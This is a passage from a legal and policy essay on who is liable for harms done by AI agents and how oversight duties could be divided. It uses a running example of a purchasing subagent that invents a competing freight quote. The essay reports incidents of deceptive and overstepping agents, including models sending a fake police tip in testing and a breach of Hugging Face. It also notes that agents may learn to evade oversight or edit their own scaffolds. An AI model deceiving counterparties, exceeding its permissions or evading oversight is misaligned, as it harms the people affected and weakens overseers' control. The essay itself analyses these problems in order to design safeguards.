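The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI is safest if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

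On October 9 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. It threatened consequences for companies that failed to do so, but Eastland notes that it didn't specify them. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing.

Legal experts doubt that current law can do what the administration wants. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. This weakens Perault's case for regulating only use, because Hugging Face might not be able to rely on that law over the breach by OpenAI's models. Stanciuc also reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, but for which nobody is liable under current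 law. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers liable if they didn't reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability that would cover users as well as makers. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

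Senator Mark Warner wants AI agents to operate like fiduciaries, which would require them to put the user's interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. That duty might have helped Heyneman in Davos, but it would do little for the carrier, which was on the other side of the negotiation.

### Whether existing law is enough

Herbosch makes the best case for existing law. He argues that AI agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume, and that the developer is usually best able to prevent harm, since it chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards. He thinks users should be responsible when they understand a risk and take it anyway, as when a doctor relies solely on a chatbot's analysis to treat a patient. He also warns that too much liability could delay products whose later versions would benefit everyone, so society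 should perhaps bear some of the risk.

But Herbosch would change current law by treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers liable without fault. He accepts that victims will bear the burden of proof unless courts or lawmakers ease it. The European Commission proposed a law that would have helped victims prove causation, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for EU liability rules after recent incidents with agents, some of them during testing.

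Bessent's position has a similar problem. His principle that creators should be liable for whatever their products do would make them pay even when they were careful, and existing US law mostly doesn't require that of software developers. Trahan's draft is closer to that principle than the laws Bessent wants to rely on.

The gap looks largest for model developers, as Rossini also argues. For physical injuries, judges could probably close much of it by adjusting the rules on defects and causation. For financial losses like the carrier's, the limits on negligence and product liability both protect the developer, and courts are unlikely to abandon both for AI alone. If lawmakers want developers to be liable for such losses, they will probably have to pass a law that says so.

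### Who would pay the carrier

The table gives the likely results for step 5 of the freight example, assuming that the distributor runs the agent itself.

| Route | Laboratory | Software firm | Distributor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Very unlikely to pay, because the loss is financial and its cause hard to prove | Careless if a price check was cheap, but the loss is still only financial | Might pay for negligent misrepresentation | Liable only if personally careless |
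| Agency law | Not liable | Not liable as a mere supplier | Liable if the manager was careless, or if a court treats the subagent like an employee | Not liable, since the agent works for the company |
| Contract | No contract with the carrier | No contract with the carrier | The carrier may be able to cancel, and in England claim damages | Not a party to the contract |
| Product liability | Not liable for financial loss | Not liable for financial loss | Did not make the product | Did not make the product |

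The distributor is the carrier's best target on every route that might succeed. This is reasonably fair, because the distributor chose to use the agent and kept the savings. The manager will probably pay nothing, since claimants usually prefer to sue the employer, which has more money. But the distributor could still discipline the manager for a lie that only software could realistically have caught.

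The distributor could then try to recover its loss from the software firm under their contract. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that AI providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability or require arbitration. If the firm's terms cap its liability at a year's fees, for example, the distributor may have to absorb most of a large loss, even though the firm could have prevented it with a $30,000 price check. The firm's contract with the laboratory that trained the model may contain a similar cap, in which case the laboratory would pay little of the loss.

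## Treating the agent as the operator

Under ordinary liability law, the carrier has to find a person or company to hold responsible for a quote that software wrote. Some lawmakers and scholars would instead give the software a legal role of its own. Several US states have done this for driverless cars, and there are now similar proposals for AI agents. Such a proposal shifts responsibility only if some person or company ends up owing money or a duty that it didn't owe before.

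### Three meanings of "operator"

In the EU's AI Act, "operator" is only the collective term for the regulated parties. Anthropic uses the word for a business or individual that builds a product on its models, while OpenAI's published guidelines call roughly the same party a "developer". In the law on vehicles and machines, an operator is the party that runs a machine and is responsible for it while it runs.

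In the freight example, the software firm and the distributor are both operators under the EU's definition. Only the firm is an operator in Anthropic's sense, and the distributor is the obvious candidate in the machine sense. The proposals below concern the machine sense, although Anthropic's sense becomes relevant again when agents instruct other agents.

### Who drives a driverless car

In February 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets US safety standards for new vehicles, told Google that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver of a planned car with no steering wheel or pedals, because no occupant could drive it. Google had asked who the driver would be because some standards refer to one, for example by requiring that the driver can see certain warning lights.

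The letter interpreted standards for building cars and did not address who pays after a crash. Google still had to show that its car met each standard, including one that required a foot-operated brake regardless of who counted as the driver.

State laws go further, but they differ. Florida deems an engaged driving system to be the vehicle's operator, whether or not a person is on board. Michigan has a similar rule for deciding whether a vehicle obeyed traffic law. A 2017 Texas law instead treated the owner of the driving system as the operator for traffic law. Georgia's definition includes a person who causes the vehicle to move with the system engaged. Depending on the state, the operator of the same driverless taxi could be the software, the company that owns the software, or whoever started the trip.

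Without the Florida and Michigan rules, a car with nobody at the wheel would break any law that requires an operator. But software can't pay a fine or compensate an injured cyclist. Michigan deals with this separately for some driverless fleets by making the manufacturer assume liability when its system is at fault. That liability rule would work just as well if the law had never called the software an operator.

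### California's notices and Britain's two companies

Until this summer, California had no good way to deal with a driverless car that ran a red light. A spokesperson for its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the Miami Herald that new rules would address "the gap in how moving violations are handled". Since July 1, 2026, the process has worked like this:

1. A police officer who sees an apparent violation issues a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer of the driving technology.
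2. The manufacturer sends the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as potentially dangerous. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that a company that misses the deadline may lose its permit.
3. The DMV investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

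The notice matters because it threatens the manufacturer's permit. According to a California State Assembly document, Cruise, a robotaxi company, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. The notice is not a traffic ticket, and the statute behind it, *Vehicle Code section 38752*, sets no fine, creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and lets the manufacturer dispute the violation.

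The DMV can also impose narrower penalties. Under rules it announced in April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it can limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles may drive. On November 17 it banned the robotaxi company Waymo from state freeways, calling its vehicles an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Some of the robotaxis had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

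California did all this without making the software an operator. A draft from the California DMV defined the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if there was none, the person who engaged the system. The definitions in the adopted text, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, don't include this one. The notice goes to the manufacturer, so the police don't need to know who the operator was.

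Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's old responsibilities between companies. An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the company that developed the vehicle or its software, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is expected to take over, a *licensed operator* must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. If someone is expected to take over, that person is the *user-in-charge*. They generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but they must take control when the car signals a handover and still have duties such as keeping it insured.

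An injured person can claim from the vehicle's insurer under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, without having to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Regulators can fine the authorised entity or the licensed operator, or withdraw its permission. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the 2024 Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

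| Scheme | Who answers for the driving | Who pays an injured person | Who faces a penalty | Who keeps other duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | The driving system, as deemed operator | Whoever is liable under ordinary law, or their insurer | The deeming rule names no person or company | The owner, for registration and insurance |
| Texas (2017 law) | The owner of the driving system | Whoever is liable under ordinary law, or their insurer | The owner of the driving system | The owner, for registration and insurance |
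| California | The manufacturer | Whoever is liable, but the manufacturer must prove in advance that it can pay | The manufacturer, through its permit | The manufacturer, for reports and remote support, and the owner, for the owner's own insurance |
| Britain | The authorised self-driving entity | The vehicle's insurer first | The authorised entity or licensed operator, each for its own duties | The licensed operator or the user-in-charge |

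California's rules for self-driving cars blur the line between development and use by giving the manufacturer duties that continue while other people use its cars, an approach that could also suit AI agents. Before the public rides in its cars, a manufacturer must test them and present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Once the cars are on the road, it must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct its fleet to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order.

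A manufacturer must also certify that its vehicles *can't* drive themselves outside the conditions it has declared, such as certain roads. This is stricter than the EU's approach to intended purpose, which depends on how the provider describes its agent. A software firm under a California-style rule would have to make its purchasing agent unable to shortlist job applicants.

Other parts of these schemes would be harder to copy. A police officer can apply the traffic code from the roadside, but no comparable code covers a purchasing agent's messages, and nobody watches them. California also requires manufacturers to show that they can pay for injury, death and property damage, but not for purely financial loss like the carrier's.

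### Agents with duties but no rights

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors". The law would attribute a legal actor's actions to the actor itself and would impose duties on it, but it need not give the actor any rights. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A human who acts for someone else must still obey the law. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes them, agency law relies on this to prevent principals from "unjustly" benefiting from harm done on their behalf.
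2. An AI agent that simply does what its user wants has no such duty, and it doesn't fear prison or disgrace.
3. Today's models can already read laws in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability.
4. The law should therefore require agents to refuse illegal orders, and to refuse illegal means of carrying out legal ones. It should also require people to design them that way, at least where the stakes are high.

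The fourth step covers the freight example, because the manager's order was legal and only the subagent's method was wrong. It is also a reply to Perault's comparison of AI to a hammer. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that people should blame the stabber and not the knife. But they think that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

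One difficulty is that many laws depend on what someone intended or knew. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention can be understood as a plan or disposition to bring something about, which doesn't require feelings or consciousness. Suppose the log shows that the rate-comparison tool returned a price of $1,000, and that the subagent planned to pressure the carrier and then quoted $900. On this view, the subagent intended to deceive. If the tool had returned an out-of-date price of $900, the subagent could have sent the same quote without intending to deceive, so even an agent that never knowingly broke the law would still need a price check.

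The more serious worry is that a company could use the agent to avoid responsibility. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, reports a recurring concern that "legal actor" status might deflect attention from developers. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the status more accurately describes what developers and users do, which is to create and direct a new kind of actor, and that developers and users should have to make sure this actor obeys the law. They add that without duties for agents, companies could replace employees who have legal duties with software that has none.

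This reply works only because it also places duties on people. If a court found that the subagent had broken its own duty, there would be no assets to seize and no one to punish, and switching it off would hurt only its owner. The agent's duty is in effect a standard for judging whether a company built or chose the agent properly.

O'Keefe and colleagues list several duties that lawmakers could attach to that standard. For example, lawmakers could require developers to take reasonable care to make their agents law-following, or hold a company strictly liable for deploying an agent that isn't. They also suggest that lawmakers might extend negligence to purely financial losses when an agent acts unlawfully. This would remove the carrier's biggest obstacle to suing the software firm, if the false quote was unlawful and not just a mistake.

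They doubt that lawsuits are enough, because illegal behaviour can be hard to detect, causation is hard to prove, and some defendants can't pay. In high-stakes settings, they would require an agent to pass a test of how well it follows the law before anyone deploys it. They support this most strongly for AI agents used by governments, since officials are often immune from lawsuits. They are more cautious about private companies, where an approval system could slow innovation and restrict people's freedom.

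Some participants at the workshop thought the proposal didn't go far enough. They argued that it would be unfair to decide whether an agent had broken a duty without giving it some rights, such as the right to a lawyer and an appeal. The report agrees that some rights may be necessary, though many fewer than a person has. But if the court is really deciding whether a company designed its agent properly, the company can defend itself and the agent may not need a lawyer.

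Obeying the law also does less to prevent harm when an agent acts than when a person does. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when humans do them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI. A buyer who hints vaguely at better offers probably breaks no law, but if thousands of purchasing agents did it all day, carriers might stop believing anything customers told them about the market.

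### The agent's conduct as evidence of human fault

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes letting courts examine the agent's behaviour as if it were acting for itself, without giving it legal status. This would be a *legal fiction*, something courts treat as true for a limited purpose. The paper calls the fiction "permeable" because a court would look through it to the people whose choices shaped the agent.

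In the main example, a user makes a lawful request for a report on market trends. The agent starts several subagents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright owner can't sue any of the agents. The user gave only a general instruction, didn't know about the copying and couldn't supervise it, while the developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses. Each can therefore point to the agent's independence as a defence.

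Mukherjee and Chang would have the court examine three features of the agent, each as a substitute for something courts normally look for in a person. The table applies them to the false freight quote.

| Feature of the agent | What it stands in for | Possible evidence in the freight example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | The subagent kept pushing for a lower rate, and its instructions mentioned no limits |
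| Predictive processing | Foresight | Its log shows that it expected a rival's price to make the carrier give way |
| Safety architecture | Standard of care | The scaffold had no step that compared quoted prices with the tool's results |

The court would then draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide the blame among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. In the freight example, the missing price check would count against the software firm, and the target without limits would count against the manager.

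The framework is weakest where it infers human fault from the agent's conduct. If a subagent lies to try to get a low price, the lie shows what its training and instructions produced, but not that anyone at the firm wanted or expected it to lie. The safety architecture is much better evidence of fault, because people decided what to put in it. A court can already consider a missing safeguard in an ordinary negligence case, so when it comes to safety architecture, the framework mostly organises a familiar inquiry.

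Mukherjee and Chang describe their framework as an evidentiary tool that strengthens current legal doctrines, and they don't claim to replace them. They also call it both a sword and a shield, so it could help a careful company show that it was not at fault. That seems fair if the company's safeguards worked in practice, but less fair if they existed mainly on paper.

The framework would probably help the copyright owner more than the carrier. Copyright law compensates financial losses, so proving who was responsible may be enough to win. The carrier could prove that the software firm was careless and still lose, because the carrier's loss was purely financial. The framework can change who wins when the main obstacle is proof, but by itself it doesn't create a new duty, add anyone who must pay, or shift responsibility.

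### Agents with their own assets

Legal personhood is the most ambitious proposal. Companies are already legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and go to court, though nobody thinks they are conscious. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes using this existing legal form for AI. An AI system would run an operating company with a fixed purpose, inside a holding company that humans control. The humans could reverse the arrangement, and the holding company would carry ultimate liability. Brensing, who runs the AGI Rights Project, also hopes AI systems could gradually earn more independence this way.

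Someone harmed by the agent could then sue the operating company. Hadfield and Koh, cited by Brensing, point out that an agent with legal personhood would need its own assets for a court to seize. Mukherjee and Chang describe a rough precedent in Roman law. A slave could manage a fund called a *peculium* and do business with it. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but for other deals related to the fund, creditors could recover only up to its value.

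Because of that limit, personhood could protect companies. In the invented figures used earlier for negligence, the software firm's agents cause an expected $100,000 of losses a year through false prices, and a price check would cost $30,000. Suppose the firm moves its agents into a separate company that holds $20,000. Victims could then collect at most $20,000, so the firm would save money by leaving out the check. The legal scholar LoPucki made a similar objection in 2017, warning that companies run by algorithms would make it easier to evade responsibility.

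Brensing proposes making the holding company ultimately liable and setting rules on transparency and purpose, which would prevent the evasion. But if the holding company pays whenever the operating company can't, responsibility stays with the humans who control the holding company, and the agent's personhood adds little beyond separate accounts. If the holding company doesn't pay, the arrangement protects it at the victims' expense.

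The proposal makes more sense for agents that have no identifiable owner. Brensing cites work on "orphan" AI systems, whose principal has disappeared, and argues that rules for keeping a human responsible can't help when no human is meaningfully involved. A fund set aside for the agent would give victims money to claim. But someone has to create the fund, and the anonymous person who ran the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer would have had little reason to register a company for it first.

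It is also hard to decide what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) addresses this problem, and *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists that paper among recent work on legal personhood. The freight agent and its subagent may run on the same weights, which may also serve thousands of other customers, and the subagent may exist for only ten minutes. If every agent needs its own fund, the main agent could give risky work to a subagent with almost no money. If they share a fund, that fund is hard to distinguish from the distributor's own. The best reply is to count registered companies instead of agents, as Brensing's structure does, but then the company is the legal person and the agent is just the software it uses to operate.

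Compulsory insurance would deal with the lack of assets more directly. If the software firm had to insure its agents for all the harm they caused, an insurer might charge about $100,000 a year to cover false prices, and much less if the firm built the check. The firm would then have a reason to spend $30,000 on the check. This works only if insurers can tell safe agents from dangerous ones. According to Lawfare, sceptics at the workshop noted that cyber insurance, a similar field, doesn't seem to have improved security much.

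Treating an agent as the operator doesn't require making it a legal person. California accepts insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance from manufacturers of self-driving cars, and Britain makes the insurer pay when a self-driving car causes an accident. Neither treats the car as a person. At least two US states, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have ruled out legal personhood for AI.

### When one agent instructs another

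In step 4 of the freight example, the main agent starts a subagent and tells it to negotiate. In some commercial products, the subagent then acts without involving the user. Google's documentation, which Mukherjee and Chang cite, describes subagents that use tools without asking the user to confirm each use.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude should relate to agents it directs as an operator or user relates to Claude. If an agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat this as a report that someone gave approval, not as the approval itself. The constitution also suggests asking whether the humans in charge would approve of a message between agents if they fully understood it.

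If the laboratory in the freight example had the same guidelines, there would be three operators. The software firm would be the main agent's operator, because it built a product on the laboratory's model. The main agent would be the subagent's operator, because it wrote the instructions. The distributor would be the operator in the sense used for machines, because it runs both agents.

Only the distributor's role has much to do with legal responsibility. The guidelines determine whose instructions a model should follow, and how far. They are not a statute, and Anthropic can rewrite them. A developer's training document can't give a model a legal duty by comparing it to an operator, or relieve the software firm or the distributor of one.

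The guidelines could still matter as evidence. A laboratory that publishes rules for how its models instruct subagents can hardly argue that it didn't foresee them doing so. If the log showed that the main agent had told the subagent to invent a price, the carrier could point out that the manager would probably not have approved of that message. This might help show that the model didn't meet the laboratory's own standard, although that wouldn't by itself make the laboratory negligent.

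Agency law has a better-developed rule for humans who delegate. An agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If the distributor hired a freight broker, and the broker hired a negotiator who lied, the distributor could hold the broker responsible. If the broker were software, the distributor could not hold it responsible and would have to seek a remedy from the software firm that let it start subagents.

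More layers of subagents wouldn't change this. If the main agent started ten subagents and each of those started ten more, none of the 111 agents could pay the carrier. The number of agents matters for tracing what happened, but not for deciding which companies should be held responsible.

### What the carrier would gain

The table compares the proposals by whether they would give the carrier someone new to claim from.

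| Proposal | Who would owe something new | Result for the carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Call the agent the operator | No one | No one new to sue |
| Give the agent legal duties, with no matching duties for people | No one | A finding against software that can't pay |
| Make companies build or deploy only law-following agents, and pay for financial losses if they don't | The software firm, and perhaps the laboratory or distributor | A claim against a company that could have prevented the lie |
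| Treat the agent's conduct as evidence | No one | Easier proof, but the same limits on financial loss |
| Make the agent a legal person with a small fund | The fund, possibly in place of a company | Perhaps less than under current law |
| Require insurance for agents | An insurer, and whoever pays the premiums | Payment, if the policy covers financial loss and someone insured is liable |

The duty on companies and the insurance requirement move responsibility. Both are rules for people and companies, so lawmakers could adopt either without deciding what an agent is. Mukherjee and Chang's framework is less useful, but it may help a court find existing fault.

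Treating the agent as the operator could even leave the carrier worse off. The carrier's best claim is currently against the distributor, and that claim is strongest if the subagent is legally the distributor's instrument. If the agent were legally an operator, the distributor could argue that the quote was someone else's act, much as Air Canada did with its chatbot. California's AB 316 already prevents defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, and any law that gave agents their own legal status would need a similar rule.

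## Dividing the duty of oversight

Liability rules determine who pays the carrier after the false quote is sent. Preventing another one requires oversight, which means monitoring a running system and having the power to stop or correct it. The laboratory, the software firm and the distributor can each do only part of this work.

### Power, knowledge and benefit

A lawmaker might give a company an oversight duty because it has the power to intervene, because it knows about the risk, or because it benefits from the activity. All three reasons favor giving the duty to the courier in the van, who can brake, can see the road and earns the fee.

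The duty to oversee an agent can fall on different companies depending on whether it is assigned by knowledge, power or benefit. Suppose a laboratory discovers in new tests that its model tends to invent competing offers when given a savings target. A software firm hosts a purchasing agent that uses the model, and could send every customer an update overnight that blocks unverified prices. A distributor using the agent pays less for freight and has heard nothing about the tests. The duty would fall on the laboratory if assigned by knowledge, on the software firm if assigned by power, and on the distributor if assigned by benefit. The laboratory could withdraw the model, but that would also shut down products that never negotiate. The distributor could switch its agent off, but it has no reason to unless someone tells it about the tests.

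Power seems the best ground for deciding who must act, because a duty to stop something is useless if the company that owes it can't stop it. The laboratory can tell the firm what it found, so its knowledge supports a duty to report more than a duty to supervise freight negotiations. The distributor's benefit is a good reason to make it bear some of the cost, perhaps by paying more for an agent with a price check.

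But if duties depended only on power, companies could escape them by giving up power. The software firm could have its customers run the agent on their own computers, with no way to update or stop it from outside. A law can prevent this by requiring a company that knows about a risk, or profits from it, to get the power to deal with it.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar problem in the United States, where software providers have sometimes pushed the job of managing risk onto end users. They warn that this can fail when the people responsible have little practical control. They also think the model's provider should handle some protections because that is more efficient. For example, it is more reliable for the provider to train a model not to reproduce sensitive data than for every firm that builds an agent on the model to add its own filter.

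### What EU law requires of providers and deployers

Under the EU's AI Act, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and deployers must assign people to do so. These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest, and they won't cover the ordinary freight agent, which isn't high-risk. The version that chooses self-employed drivers is a better example of how the duties are divided.

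*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the driver-hiring agent, a built-in measure might be a screen that holds each shortlist until a person releases it. The distributor might also check the drivers the agent rejected each week.

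The provider must also make it possible, so far as is appropriate and proportionate, for the people overseeing the system to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a "safe state".

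*Recital 73*, in Mishcon de Reya's edition, adds that the system should, where appropriate, have constraints that it cannot override. This is important for agents that can edit their own scaffolds. One of the compliance problems Nannini and colleagues list is that reinforcement learning (training by reward) may lead agents to evade oversight.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, sets out the deployer's duties. The distributor would have to use the agent according to the provider's instructions, monitor it, and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior clerk who can't overrule the agent's shortlist wouldn't have the necessary authority. The distributor would also have to keep any of the agent's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. If it had reason to think that following the instructions could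 create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to tell the provider and the regulator and stop using the agent.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will work for agents. Article 14 relies on people being able to follow what a system does in real time and to halt it or reverse its actions. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it, which is hard to do when an agent may face situations nobody has seen before. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to restore.

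Suppose someone presses the stop button after the driver-hiring agent has dropped ten drivers but before it has hired their replacements. The agent stops in an unsafe state because ten loads now have no driver. The software firm could have prevented this by making the agent hire the replacements before it dropped anyone. Careful design can therefore address some of the objection, but it can't take back a message that a carrier has already read.

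### Whether deployers must carry out the provider's measures

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act requires providers to specify oversight measures, but that "deployers are not required to implement those measures in practice". In their view, a deployer's general duty to follow the instructions doesn't clearly extend to setting up complex oversight, and its duty to monitor requires only passive observation and, if a risk appears, suspension. If they are right, the distributor could ignore the instruction to check rejected drivers every week.

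The text of the Act mostly points the other way:

1. Article 14 allows some oversight measures to be ones that the provider identifies and the deployer implements.
2. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the instructions for use to include "the human oversight measures referred to in Article 14".
3. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system in accordance with those instructions.
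4. So a deployer that ignores the oversight measures in the instructions breaches Article 26(1).

Two other passages support this reading. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The distributor can therefore decide who does the weekly check, but the provision would make little sense if nobody had to do it. Article 26(1), which sets out the duty to follow instructions, also refers to Article 26(3).

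The other passage concerns the fundamental rights assessment that some deployers must complete before first using a high-risk system. *Article 27.1(e)*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires them to describe how they implement human oversight "according to the instructions for use". This duty applies to fairly few deployers. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. A freight distributor would probably not be among them, but the passage still suggests that lawmakers expected deployers to put oversight measures into practice.

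The claim by Gardhouse and colleagues seems too strong as a general statement about the Act, but there are arguments for it. No sentence in Article 26 plainly orders deployers to implement the measures, and the word "appropriate" leaves room for argument. A court could also decide that a very burdensome measure isn't an instruction for *use*.

The deployer's duty is only as demanding as the instructions the provider writes. If a software firm writes "review the agent's decisions periodically", a distributor using the agent can comply with almost no effort. If the firm writes "a trained person must examine every application in full", the distributor has to do so or break the law, and the firm can point to the instruction when something goes wrong. A provider has a reason to choose the first wording if it wants easy sales and the second if it fears lawsuits, but neither motive has much to do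 with what a reviewer can usefully check. Regulators should therefore examine whether the required measures are workable before they ask whether the deployer followed them.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's framework addresses agents directly and doesn't depend on whether a use is high-risk. The government launched it at the World Economic Forum on January 22, 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) described it as apparently the only formal framework explicitly about agentic AI. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has since revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA published the current version, 1.5, on May 20 and updated it on June 5 (*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

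IMDA's guidance is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It holds that these organisations and the people who oversee the agents remain accountable for what the agents do. Unlike the EU's two roles, it also divides the work within the organisation. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Security teams set basic protections and attack the system to find its weaknesses. Employees who use the agents take the required training and report problems.

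Dividing oversight this way would relieve the distributor's manager who typed "cut freight costs by 8%" of some responsibility. Someone senior would have decided whether an agent should negotiate with carriers at all, and a product team would have tested it. But a small distributor may not have these teams, in which case the framework offers little beyond advice to ask more of its supplier. IMDA recommends that organisations set security and performance obligations in their contracts with outside companies, and reconsider the deployment if gaps remain.

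IMDA considers continuous oversight of every agent impractical at scale, so it recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications. Taken literally, this would require the manager to check every message from the freight subagent, which would take about 20 hours. A more workable rule might require approval only when a message mentions a rival's price.

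One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can make such choices. Dayos, which sells business automation software, uses an agent for its own internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

- **60% of requests**, such as password resets: the agent handles them without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks.
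- **30%**, such as failed connections between systems: the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it.
- **10%**, such as security changes: the agent doesn't touch them.

Two of these questions would have unfavorable answers for the subagent's messages, because nobody can unsend a quote or realistically check 1,200 of them. That is a reason to set limits on the messages' content before the agent starts.

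The weakness of Singapore's framework is that it isn't binding by itself. It does cover agents like the freight agent, which fall outside the oversight duties that will bind companies in the EU.

### Whether human approval works

Both systems rely on people to notice when something is wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests, but that finding comes from ordinary use. Nobody planted harmful requests among the safe ones, so the data don't show how many errors users miss. IMDA's accounts of oversight at Dayos, Tencent and the recruitment company X0PA don't give detection rates either.

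Tencent's coding agent has two features that might help. It explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval, and it can ask again when a command resembles one the user has already allowed but looks riskier. Both seem sensible, but it is hard to know how much they help without detection rates.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take. A low override rate or very fast answers may mean that people are approving without thinking, but both signs are hard to interpret. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who sees a random selection and rejects only the harmful ones will approve about 99.9% of the actions. A company that judges reviewers by override rate could therefore mistake a perfect reviewer for a careless one who approves 100%.

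*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to test whether a system meets Article 14, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on how well the oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the driver-hiring agent has a stop button and that its reviewer attended a course, but not that the reviewer would press the button at the right moment.

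An experiment could estimate how often the reviewer catches errors. Suppose the software firm plants 50 false prices among the subagent's draft messages and doesn't send those drafts to real carriers. If the reviewer catches 40, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Catching eight out of ten would give the same estimate but an interval of about 49% to 94%, so a small test would be much less precise. The test might also overestimate the reviewer's usual detection rate, because people who expect planted errors tend to look harder. Even so, one such test would be better evidence of effective oversight than any number of approval records.

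### How much a reviewer can catch

The value of review depends heavily on which actions a reviewer sees. All the figures in the following example are invented.

An agent takes *n* = 2,000 actions a day, and a share *p* = 0.1% of them are harmful, which makes two harmful actions a day. Let *c* be the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer, and let *d* = 0.8 be the share of those that the reviewer recognises and stops. Then:

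harms missed per day = *n* · *p* · (1 − *c* · *d*)

The table compares reviewing a random 5% of actions, reviewing the 5% that a software filter flags as suspicious, and reviewing all of them. Each review takes three minutes. The table assumes that the filter's 5% contains 90% of the harmful actions.

| What the reviewer sees | *c* | Harms caught per day | Harms missed per day | Review time per day |
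|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 5% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.92 | 5 hours |
| 5% picked by a filter | 0.90 | 1.44 | 0.56 | 5 hours |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 100 hours |

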